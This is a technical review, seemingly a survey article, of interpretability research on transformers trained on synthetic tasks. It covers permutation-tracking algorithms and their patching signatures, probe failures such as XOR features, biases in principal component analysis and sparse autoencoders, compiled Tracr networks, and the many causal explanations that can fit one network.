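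To compare model sizes, they measured how well a linear regression could recover the order from each model's activations. The regression worked better in larger models and at higher frequencies. Models where it worked well also tended to have high test accuracy. For modular addition, they counted wave-like patterns that networks are known to use for this task, with similar results. Unlike the patching result, these measurements don't show that the models used the information.

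The gradient evidence comes from runs in which every hundredth batch contained 100 comparison sequences. The researchers calculated the direction in which the weights of the most relevant first-layer neurons would have to move to improve performance on the task, then measured its cosine similarity with the actual gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In batches that contained the task, the similarity was 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model.

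In the 20-million-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text had a similarity of 0.10 with the task direction, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was almost exactly 0, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A positive similarity means that training on ordinary text moves the weights towards the task, which is not harmful in itself. But the large variation in the small model fits the interference account, because the effect of ordinary text on the task's neurons was strong and changed from batch to batch.

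The experiment covers less than the theory does. Huang and colleagues varied only frequency in the language models, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define. They also did not test models above 4 billion parameters or train small models far beyond the usual length.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

These studies give three partly compatible explanations for why larger models do better. If skills are discrete, a model has either learned a skill or not, and a larger model has room for more of them. If features compete for capacity, a task can also be partly learned or repeatedly forgotten. If optimisation is the main obstacle, a small model has room for the missing skills but hasn't learned them yet. The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation implies.

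| Experiment | Discrete skills | Competition for capacity | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model much longer | Missing skills stay missing | Missing features stay missing | The model catches up |
| Space out the same number of examples | No effect | Rare tasks suffer, mostly in small models | Depends on the optimiser |
| Change only the optimiser | Same skills in the end | Same features in the end | Different skills |
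| Follow one skill over repeated runs | A sudden drop in every run | Partial gains and losses | Depends on the optimiser |

Longer training has so far produced evidence of a capacity limit only in the regression tasks, where small networks made no further progress in a million steps. Small OLMo models also level off, which suggests the same limit, but this evidence would be more convincing if the levelling-off persisted in models trained for many times longer than usual.

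Spacing affected both the regression tasks and the language models, which counts against the idea that a model only needs a fixed number of examples per skill. The optimiser could be partly responsible. The regression networks used a version of Adam whose running estimate of gradient sizes covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. The longest gap was 1,280 steps, so most of the previous rare batch's contribution to this estimate would have faded. Repeating the experiment with plain SGD would show how much of the spacing effect depends on Adam.

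Changing Adam's settings altered the parameter exponent in multitask sparse parity, which suggests that optimisation matters as well as capacity. But Liu and colleagues compared the networks after a fixed 100,000 steps, and the differences might disappear with longer training.

The hardest question to test is whether skills in language models are discrete. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues examined the loss on single tokens in Pythia, a family of language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings. For a few tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it fell gradually over several sizes. There was only one run per size, so some sharp drops could be noise. The gradual improvements are not strong evidence against discrete skills, because a token may depend on many skills learned at different sizes. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably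 their riskiest assumption and acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

They also tried to find the skills by sorting 10,000 tokens into groups with similar gradients. The group sizes roughly followed a power law with exponent −1.24, while the scaling of the loss implied −1.08. But on multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. That error of about 0.3 is larger than the 0.16 difference they were trying to interpret.

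Another test is to remove the common tasks from the training data. If tasks only compete for capacity, this should help a small model learn the rare ones. If a rare task builds on common ones, removing them should make it harder to learn, as happened with the 16-bit parity. For language models, researchers could add a simple artificial task to the training data, a second that builds on it, and a third that is equally hard but unrelated. Removing the simple task should then hurt performance on the second and leave performance on the third unchanged or slightly better.

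## Finding out which algorithm a model has learned

To find out how a model computes its answers, a researcher can list the algorithms that would solve the task, predict the probing results, patching results and errors that each would produce, and compare the trained model with these predictions. Li and colleagues, whose work on rearranged objects came up in the first section, call the pattern predicted for an algorithm its signature.

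### Tracking three objects

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and go through four moves. The model has to give the order after each move.

| Move | Order afterwards | Number of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BAC | 1 |
| Swap the last two | BCA | 1 |
| Swap the first two | CBA | 1 |
| Move the first object to the end | BAC | 2 |

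The sequence of moves matters. The first two moves turn ABC into BCA, but in the opposite order they turn it into CAB.

Any permutation can be made from swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The four moves above contain five swaps, so the final order is odd. Only three of the six possible orders are odd (BAC, ACB and CBA), so knowing the parity rules out half of the answers. Parity is also simpler to track than the full order, because it doesn't depend on the sequence in which the moves are made. If we write 1 for an odd move and 0 for an even one, the example becomes 1110, and the final order is odd or even according to whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

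The version with five objects has 120 possible orders, 60 of each parity. It is popular because many other problems about a changing state, such as evaluating a Boolean expression, can be converted into it.

### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues considered four ways in which a transformer might solve the task:

- The sequential algorithm applies one move per layer, so the order after the fourth move is ready only after the third has been dealt with.
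- The parallel algorithm needs the same number of layers for any sequence length. For three objects, it can treat every move as a rotation, a swap or both. It then counts the rotations modulo 3, reversing the direction of each one that follows an odd number of swaps. Five objects probably require more layers as the sequence gets longer.
- The associative algorithm combines neighbouring moves into larger and larger groups. In the example, the first two moves together move the first object to the end, and the last two together swap the last two objects. Applying these two results to ABC gives BCA and then BAC. Each layer doubles the size of the groups, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.
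- The parity-associative algorithm computes the parity of all the moves in a few early layers. It then uses grouping to work out the rest, such as which of the three odd orders is correct.

To tell these apart by patching, Li and colleagues changed the first move of a sequence so that the final order changed too. They then copied activations from the original run into the changed run, at one layer and for every position up to a chosen point. This restores the original answer only if, at that layer, information about the first move has not yet passed the copied positions on its way to the final position.

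The table shows the expected results for eight moves. The second column gives the shortest prefix that restores the answer after zero, one, two and three layers.

| Algorithm | Prefix needed | Orders a probe can read | Parities a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | One more per layer | Same as orders, or none |
| Parallel, taking two layers | 1, 1, 8, 8 | All at once | All at once |
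| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Twice as many per layer | Same as orders, or none |
| Parity-associative | Depends on parity | Twice as many per layer | All at once, in early layers |

For the parity-associative algorithm, the result depends on whether the original and changed first moves have the same parity. If they do, the pattern is the same as for the associative algorithm. If they don't, once the model has computed the parity, a prefix that stops short of the final position can restore everything except the parity, so the model's answer shifts only part of the way back.

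### What the trained models did

Li and colleagues generated a million distinct sequences of 100 moves for three objects and another million for five, and trained on 90% of each set. Most of their models started as Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text. A 12-layer model that processed one move per layer could track only about 12 of the 100 moves, so high accuracy on long sequences is evidence against the sequential algorithm.

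The training data gave the correct order after every move, which probably helped some models learn the parity of all 100 moves. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on the parity of 20 bits. The models failed when the training data gave only the final answer, but 644 sequences were enough when it gave the running parity at every position. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) also reports that transformers needed frequent labels of this kind to track permutations in traces of running code.

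The trained models fell into two groups, one with the associative signature and one with the parity-associative signature. Both types appeared even among runs that differed only in the order of the training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or of a fully parallel one, though a parallel solution exists for three objects. For every model, probing and patching gave the same classification.

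In parity-associative models, a probe could read the parity from early layers. At around the second layer of models trained on three objects, a probe for the full order gave the correct answer a probability of about one third, as expected if the activations revealed only the parity. Patching the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. In some associative models, a linear probe couldn't read the parity at any layer, and in others it could read it only at the last layer.

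In parity-associative models for three objects, the activations near the output formed a triangular prism, with one corner for each of the six orders. The even orders were at one triangular end and the odd orders at the other, and each long edge joined an even order to an odd one. These pairings differed from model to model. The arrangement was less tidy with five objects, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models complete the answer with a brittle method, perhaps based partly on memorisation.

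The two kinds of model also made different errors. Li and colleagues found the sequence length at which each model's accuracy dropped below 98%. In associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full order dropped below 98% at the same length. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the full order right. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

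Some attention heads in the early layers of parity-associative models attended mainly to odd moves, which a model has to count to find the parity. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd moves than to even ones. The highest score with three objects was 90.1% in a parity-associative model and 3.3% in an associative one, and with five objects it was 83.6% and 5.9%. In associative models, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree, with later layers connecting positions further apart.

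### Learning the parity first

The two types already differed early in training. Associative models got better at the parity and the full order together. Parity-associative models first learned the parity for all 100 positions and only then the full order. They also tended to take longer and to end with a higher loss.

The accuracy on the full order is the accuracy on the parity multiplied by the accuracy among answers with the right parity. A model that has learned only the parity of three objects scores 1 × 1/3, or 33%. A model that gets both the parity and the rest partly right could also score 33%, so plotting the two factors separately makes the phases easier to see.

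*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) applies the same kind of calculation to a game in which potions transform stones. Each round uses eight of 108 possible stones. The model's input included examples of the potions' effects, except for one pair of potions. Without those examples, the eight stones split into two unconnected halves. The model had to infer the missing effect, which always turns a stone into one from the other half.

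The model first learned to choose among the eight stones. Next it learned which stone was correct within the correct half, while choosing that half at most about 50% of the time. Last, it learned to choose the correct half. A number attached to each stone showed which stones were neighbours, so the model could narrow down the answer without knowing how the halves fitted together. Models therefore don't always follow the parity-associative models in learning the broad distinction before the finer one.

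### What determines the algorithm

Li and colleagues compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with pretrained or random starting weights and up to 12 different orders of the training data. Size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, pretrained or not. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they weren't. The two designs differ in several ways, including how they represent position, and the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

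Training models to predict only the parity first led them to learn the parity-associative algorithm afterwards. This happened with GPT-2 and with pretrained Pythia models, which would normally have learned the associative algorithm. Adding a loss term that made the parity readable from an early layer had the same effect.

To push models the other way, Li and colleagues trained them to predict the next token in artificial documents made up of the six three-object permutations. They generated the documents with a topic model, in which each document mixes a few topics and each topic favours certain tokens. GPT-2 and Pythia models with random starting weights then always learned the associative algorithm. A second set of topics gave the same result. It is unclear why this task has that effect, but extra training on the same tokens can't explain it, because training on documents of random permutations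 left the proportions of the two algorithms unchanged.

The evidence for steering is less direct than the evidence that the two types exist. In these experiments, Li and colleagues classified models after 10,000 steps by comparing how well they predicted the parity and the full order at different lengths. A model that has just trained on parity is already better at predicting it, so it could look parity-associative at that point without using the parity to find the full order. Patching the final models would be a stronger test.

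The size of the starting weights can also affect which sorting algorithm a transformer learns. According to *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), some models learn a two-stage algorithm that works on lists longer than those in training, and others learn a single-stage algorithm that doesn't. When the starting weights in both layers were very small, models learned each algorithm about half the time. When the weights were very large, models learned the single-stage algorithm in nearly every run.

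### Why a matching signature is not enough

Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that shows the associative signature may not be using the associative algorithm. For example, the signature doesn't show how the model combines two moves. With five objects there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs of moves, and each pair occurs consecutively about 6,200 times in the 900,000 training sequences, so a model could memorise the result for every pair.

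To test for this, *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) excludes certain pairs of consecutive moves from the training sequences, then tests the model on sequences that contain those pairs.

More generally, several explanations can pass the same causal test. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found different algorithms that each perfectly matched the same network's internal computation under interventions. Researchers have also disagreed about how networks combine just two permutations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that these networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) could not replicate some of their evidence and argued that the networks instead sort permutations into classes.

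A researcher could test for the associative algorithm more precisely by replacing one intermediate result and predicting the exact answer. In the four-move example, after the first round of grouping, the second position should contain the combined effect of the first two moves, which is to move the first object to the end. The researcher could replace the activations at that position with those from a different pair of moves that has the same combined effect, such as doing nothing and then moving the first object to the end. The final answer should still be BAC. If the replacement comes from a pair that leaves the order unchanged, the answer should become ACB. In a parity-associative model, the researcher could instead change only the direction that represents the parity, and the answer should switch to the other order on the same edge of the prism.

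In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran this kind of test on recurrent networks trained to track even permutations of five objects. Partway through training, the networks could track where two of the objects were but not how the other three were arranged. Zhang and Li copied only a three- to seven-dimensional part of one run's internal state into another run, then continued with the second run's remaining moves. Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions matched the result of applying those moves to the two objects' copied locations. When they replaced everything except those dimensions, the predictions mostly followed from the second run's original locations.

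An even stricter approach is to turn an explanation into a proof, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found structure in the two-permutation networks that both earlier accounts had missed. They wrote a program that uses their explanation and the network's weights to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A wrong explanation can lower this bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy.

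For five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as checking every pair. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. But these networks had one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, so a similar proof for a 12-layer transformer and 100 moves would be far harder.

### Formulas that agree on every valid sequence

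Well-chosen inputs can sometimes distinguish two methods without patching. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on number sequences that follow a fixed rule. In one case, each number is the sum of the previous three, modulo 127. The same sequences also follow a simpler formula, which doubles the last number and subtracts the number four places before the new one. After 1, 1, 1, 3, for example, the rule gives 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 and the simpler formula gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

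The two formulas always agree on valid sequences but usually disagree on sequences that break the rule. For example, after 5, 1, 2, 3, the rule gives 6 and the shortcut gives 1. Chen and colleagues fed random numbers to their models and calculated which formula best fitted the predictions. This test works like a conflict set, except that its inputs could never occur in the training data.

The formula a model learned depended on how soon the shortcut became available. The shortcut above needs four earlier numbers, so it can't make the first prediction, when only three are available. When a shortcut was unavailable for only the first few predictions, models learned it easily but had trouble learning the original rule. With a longer delay, they learned the shortcut first and the rule later. With the longest delays, they learned the rule without learning the shortcut first. Giving the first prediction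 40 times as much weight in the loss also made models learn the rule, but they took longer to get the later positions right.

The researchers also warn against relying on attention patterns. Some models attended to early numbers but still predicted correctly when those numbers were random.

### Models that stop at a partial answer

Zhang and Li's work on transformers shows that a model can learn to track a permutation's parity without learning to track the full order over long sequences. Their main model had four layers and a Pythia-like architecture, and started from random weights. They trained one on permutations of four objects for five million updates. It tracked the full order for only about the first nine moves. From the 17th move on, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but when the parity was right, the full order was right only 8.28% of the time. There are 12 orders of each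 parity, so guessing among them would give 8.33%.

Parity is one case of a more general pattern. If a task uses only even permutations of four objects, the parity is always even, so it doesn't help predict the answer. But there are three ways to divide four objects into two pairs, and each even permutation either leaves these three pairings in place or rotates them. The total rotation, counted modulo 3, doesn't depend on the order of the moves, and it divides the 12 possible arrangements into three classes of four. A transformer identified the class 99.96% of the time and the exact arrangement 24.98% of the time, which again matches guessing within the class.

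Shuffling the earlier moves barely changed the models' predictions beyond the first few positions, so at that stage the models were using the moves almost as an unordered collection. Zhang and Li proved that a model which ignores the order of the moves can't do much better than this on long sequences of random moves. In five of 21 runs with a different set-up, they found transformers with other partial answers, which tracked finer classes, including one that depended on the order.

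They also investigated why training stalls. Each example still indicates which member of the class is correct, but these signals point in different directions and mostly cancel out when averaged. At the 40th move, the combined signal was between 0.8% and 3.3% of what it would have been without cancellation. Interventions on the gradients didn't establish that this cancellation causes the stall.

These results make the parity-associative signature harder to interpret early in training. A model that gets the parity right on long sequences may later learn the full order, as Li and colleagues' models did, or it may only ever learn the parity. The difference could come from pretraining or from depth, since four rounds of pairwise grouping cover only 16 moves.

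### Whether one algorithm covers every length

The associative algorithm combines moves in the same way whether there are 10 or 100. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether transformers share what they learn across sequence lengths. They measured how many examples a model needs to learn each length separately, added these numbers up, and divided the total by the number needed to learn all the lengths together. A result well above 1 means learning one length helps with the others.

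For addition modulo 5 on sequences of two to ten numbers, transformers scored about 1 or less with every type of label. When they had to write out the running totals after reading the whole input, the score was 0.28, meaning that one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as nine separate models combined. Recurrent networks scored far above 1 with the types of label that suited them. This suggests that transformers often learn a separate solution for each length. But the score is based on how much data the models need, not on their internals, so it can't rule out that a transformer uses a single algorithm that is harder to find when the lengths are mixed.

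Tests on longer sequences also suggest that the solutions depend on length. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained models on two to ten swaps of five coloured balls and tested them on 11 to 19. A seven-layer transformer got every ball right in 28.1% of the tests, although seven rounds of grouping could in principle handle 128 swaps. A transformer that applied one layer repeatedly, once per swap, did so in 90.6%.

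The repeated layer probably did not learn a strict version of the sequential algorithm. Running the layer more than once per swap improved results on longer sequences, which fits gradual refinement better than one update per swap. The advantage also depended on the input format. Adding standard position information reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 18.0%. With 20 to 40 swaps, the version without it scored only 4.6%.

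*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) describes a model that passes its final internal state from each token to the next. On sequences of swaps eight times as long as those in training, it reached 97% accuracy with five objects, while an ordinary transformer scored less than 1%. When it passed the state on only once every four tokens, it still scored 99% on the parity of 64 bits, but its accuracy on 64 permutation moves fell from 100% to 20%. This fits the fact that a model can find parity by counting in any order, whereas the objects' final order depends on the sequence of moves.

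### When the text names the objects

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to pretrained models reading descriptions of objects in seven boxes. The descriptions included changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and ended with a question about what one box contained. If a model kept track of every box as it read, a probe at the last token should be able to locate every object. If it applied the changes in successive layers, the earlier contents of the box in the question should be easiest to read in earlier layers.

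Neither prediction held in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. In CodeLlama, probes identified the locations of the objects mentioned in the text less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%), but correctly classified whether an object was in the box in question nearly 90% of the time (chance was 50%). The models seemed to collect the relevant information all at once when they reached the question.

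Tang and colleagues think the difference from the permutation models comes from the text naming each object that moves. A model can then look up the names instead of working out a chain of rearrangements. The five-object task may also be harder than most tracking problems in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) suggests problems of intermediate difficulty may be more representative of what language models have to do.

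## Checking interpretability methods against known latents

Probing and patching can identify a model's algorithm only if they are reliable. Some interpretability methods miss features that a model uses, and others find structure in networks that have learned nothing. Because the experimenter chose the latent features in a synthetic task, they can tell when a method reports the wrong ones.

### Recovering a hidden Markov chain

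*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests whether a researcher can recover hidden states from a transformer's activations. The training data comes from a hidden Markov chain with four states and six visible symbols. It has three versions, which share the same rules for moving between states but differ in how much the symbols reveal about the state. In the first state, the most common symbol appears 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one. If all four states are equally likely beforehand, seeing that symbol raises the probability of the first state from 25% to 83%, 60% or 35%, respectively.

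X trained five two-layer transformers on each version. All 15 came within about 0.03 bits per symbol of the best possible predictor, so poor training can't explain a failure to find the states. The analysis had four steps:

1. Save the activations after the second layer and sort them into four clusters of similar activations.
2. Use labelled sequences to match each cluster to a hidden state.
3. On new sequences, count how often each cluster follows each other cluster, which gives an estimated table of transition probabilities.
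4. Measure how far this table is from the true one. A perfect match scores 0, and a table that gives every next state a probability of 25% scores 0.37.

| States taken from | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Trained transformer, states shuffled | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

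In the easy version, the trained transformer clearly did better than shuffled states, but a transformer with random weights did nearly as well, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The transitions recovered in this version are therefore no evidence that training taught the model about the states. The untrained transformer probably did well because it still gives each symbol its own embedding, and the latest symbol usually identifies the state. Only the medium version showed a benefit from training, in all five runs. In the hard version, neither transformer did better than random states.

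X also used activation patching at one position to test whether the recovered states affect the output. If the four states capture what the model uses, swapping in activations from another sequence in the same recovered state should barely change the prediction. In the easy version, the prediction changed by 0.009 when the replacement came from the same state and by 0.236 when it came from a different one. The changes were 0.007 and 0.080 in the medium version, and 0.001 and 0.003 in the hard one.

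So even in the easy version, the trained model's output depends on something that differs between the clusters, but not necessarily on the hidden state. Positions in the same cluster probably often share their latest symbol, so a model that used only that symbol could produce a similar gap.

Another test inserted a cluster's average activation and compared the model's prediction with the true symbol probabilities for the matching state. In the hard version, inserting the right cluster's average reduced the error from 0.039 to 0.022, but inserting a wrong cluster's average reduced it almost as much, to 0.023. In the easy version, the right cluster's average reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong one raised it to 0.938.

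Probes gave the most misleading results. A linear probe could read the ideal predictor's probabilities for the four states from the trained model's activations, with an R² of 0.93 in the easy version and 0.78 in the hard one. A linear probe did about as well on an untrained model's activations, and a probe given only the last four symbols matched or beat both.

The study used very small models and gave the clustering method the correct number of states. After the main experiment, X added the untrained comparison for transitions and a second set of transition probabilities that gave the same overall pattern.

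A method can also work for one kind of latent and fail for another. Researchers often average a model's activations over many examples of a task to get a "task vector". *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* shows that this makes sense for dice and simple Markov chains, where activations in long sequences come to depend almost entirely on the latent task and the current token. In another dataset, where the latent is a string of 20 brackets scattered among random tokens, the activations don't settle into this pattern, and common methods for finding task vectors fail.

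### Important features that take up little room

A feature can matter greatly to a model's output but account for little of the variation in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained four-layer perceptrons to output both the value of one bit in a 32-bit input and the parity of four other bits. Each feature determined exactly one output, and the networks learned both perfectly. Yet the single bit accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its share kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while they were learning the parity.

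The gap shrank when the networks learned the parity first, so learning order explains part of it. The gap also arises because a network can represent parity in more ways, for example by responding to particular patterns of the four bits. When the researchers trained the networks on parity first and also counted the variation due to all 16 patterns, the gap disappeared.

Features present in 10% of examples also took up less of the representation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that reported several features in sequence, those reported earlier generally took up more. But the bias doesn't always favour easy features. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

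The parity mattered despite its small share. Moving the activations along the parity's direction reversed the parity answer without affecting the other answer, and this took a smaller change than reversing the single bit.

This is a problem for methods that identify the largest components. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and researchers often keep only the first few. In one of these networks, two components were enough to preserve the single bit perfectly, but accuracy on parity stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Training on additional easy features moved parity into even later components.

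Suppose an easy feature adds 3 units to the activations in one direction when it is present, and a hard feature adds 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. Each is present in half the examples. Variance grows with the square of the size, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of it and the hard feature for 10%. A researcher who kept only the largest component could correctly report that it explains 90% of the variance, but would have lost the hard feature entirely.

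Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that are mostly inactive, can have the same problem. A common version minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ on each feature's activity. If no other feature shares its direction, the loss for a feature of size m with activity a is (m − a)² + λa. This is lowest at a = m − λ/2, or at zero if m is no larger than λ/2. With λ = 2, the autoencoder would shrink the easy feature in the example from 3 to 2 and omit the hard one. In the Markov experiment, a sparse autoencoder made the recovered transitions worse in the medium and hard versions.

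Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. One common method checks whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both networks. When Lampinen and colleagues used it, two networks that each computed two parities looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only single bits.

Linear probes can also miss a feature that shares a dimension with another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which a network stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. If each is present independently 1% of the time, setting negative values of h to zero recovers f₁ with an R² of 0.99. A linear probe can't remove f₂'s contribution, so its R² never exceeds 0.5, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

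### Probes that find the XOR of two features

The opposite error is to find a feature that the model may never use. Suppose a model represents two binary features, a and b, in perpendicular directions. The four combinations form the corners of a square. The exclusive-or (XOR) of a and b is 1 at two opposite corners, and no straight line separates these from the other two. A linear probe can get at most three corners right, or 75% if all four are equally common. It can do better only if the activations contain additional information.

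The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. The inputs were statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". A linear probe could identify almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", although this information has no obvious use for predicting text.

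One proposed explanation is that the model computes feature a slightly differently when feature b is present. Suppose the activations have a third direction whose value is ε when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Since the XOR equals a + b − 2ab, a linear probe can compute it by adding a and b and giving the third direction a weight of −2/ε. If ε is 0.01, that weight is −200. This works as long as the noise in that direction is much smaller than ε, even if the difference is too small to affect the rest of the model.

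A model could also store such combinations in relatively few neurons as part of useful computation. According to *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), when only a few of m features are present at a time, a layer can represent whether both features in each pair are present, using a number of neurons that grows roughly as m^(2/3), even though the number of pairs grows as m². If a, b and a AND b can each be read linearly, so can a XOR b.

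The discussion showed that XORs with no obvious use can be linearly readable in a trained language model, which the researcher had expected to disprove. When the researcher shuffled LLaMA's weights, the probe no longer beat 75% accuracy, so randomly connected layers alone don't explain the result. But it's unclear how general the effect is. A commenter who used another model and dataset got no higher than 75%. Another reported that in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, a probe beat 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. These were all probing experiments, so they don't show whether the models use the XORs.

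XORs can also interfere with probes for ordinary features. If b is always absent from the training data of a probe for a, then a and a XOR b are identical there, and the probe may rely on both. When b is present, a XOR b has the opposite value from a. If the model represented both equally strongly, they would cancel out and the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%.

In practice, a probe for whether a statement was true worked well on "Bob" statements after training only on "Alice" statements. It generalized less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. Probes may often avoid complete failure because XORs account for less variance than the features they combine, which also makes XORs harder to find with principal component analysis. In LLaMA, "not" appeared in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

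### Networks built to follow a known program

To test methods for identifying a network's algorithm, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. They can write an algorithm in RASP, a programming language based on the operations a transformer can perform. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, then turns the program into transformer weights. Because researchers know where the compiled network stores its intermediate results, they can check whether an interpretability method finds those results.

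Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may not work on trained networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates the difference with a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. Researchers know which parts of a hand-built network compare each pair, but when a network learns the same task by gradient descent, they can't tell from its weights whether it makes those two comparisons.

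In interchange intervention training, a network learns its own weights but is trained to follow a chosen program. Suppose the program computes the parity of 1011 by finding the parity of each pair of bits, 1 and 0, and then combining them to get 1. If the experimenter replaces the first intermediate result with the one from 0011, which is 0, the program's answer becomes 0. During training, the experimenter copies the corresponding activations from the network's run on 0011 into its run on 1011 and trains the network to output 0 as well. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary distillation, which constrains only the outputs.

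In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used such networks to check a test of whether two models share a mechanism. They wrote six RASP programs that determine whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two detect duplicates by counting. They then produced 100 networks for each program, with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy, so their answers barely distinguish them.

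The test makes a variant of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then checks whether the variant's activations are closer to its original's or to the other model's. If both variants are always closer to their originals, the score is 0. If they are closer only half the time, the activations don't distinguish the two models, and the score is 1. The test doesn't require a description of either model's algorithm.

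Scores were high for networks that followed the same program. They averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the test also captured broader similarities. Sun and Toneva then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia on a task where earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, for reasons that remain unclear. The results with known programs make these scores more credible, but six programs for one task can't show how often the test would be wrong in large language models.

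### Several explanations of the same network

Several algorithms can pass the same causal test, as the previous section described. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted the explanations that fit one network, which has two hidden layers of three units each and computes the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own. Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time. Each of the 85 had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

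They also worked in the other direction, first choosing two algorithms and then searching for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, and together they had 159 possible placements in the network.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. Training one network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. The problem also occurs in tasks other than logic gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

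Flexible search methods create a further difficulty. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which specifies how the algorithm's variables correspond to the network's activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes that the test's result is always relative to the chosen alignment. The paper introduced distributed alignment search, which restricts the map to rotations and similar linear changes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, practically any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves it.

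A sufficiently flexible map can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activations that produce the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed. The main condition is that the activations still contain enough information to identify the input.

The effect also appeared in experiments. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm first identifies the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the algorithm's predictions under interventions matched the outputs of Pythia models with random weights 100% of the time, even though these models couldn't do the task. The non-linear map failed for one candidate algorithm in a simpler task, where the match stayed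 near 50% with every type of map, apparently because the non-linear map was too small.

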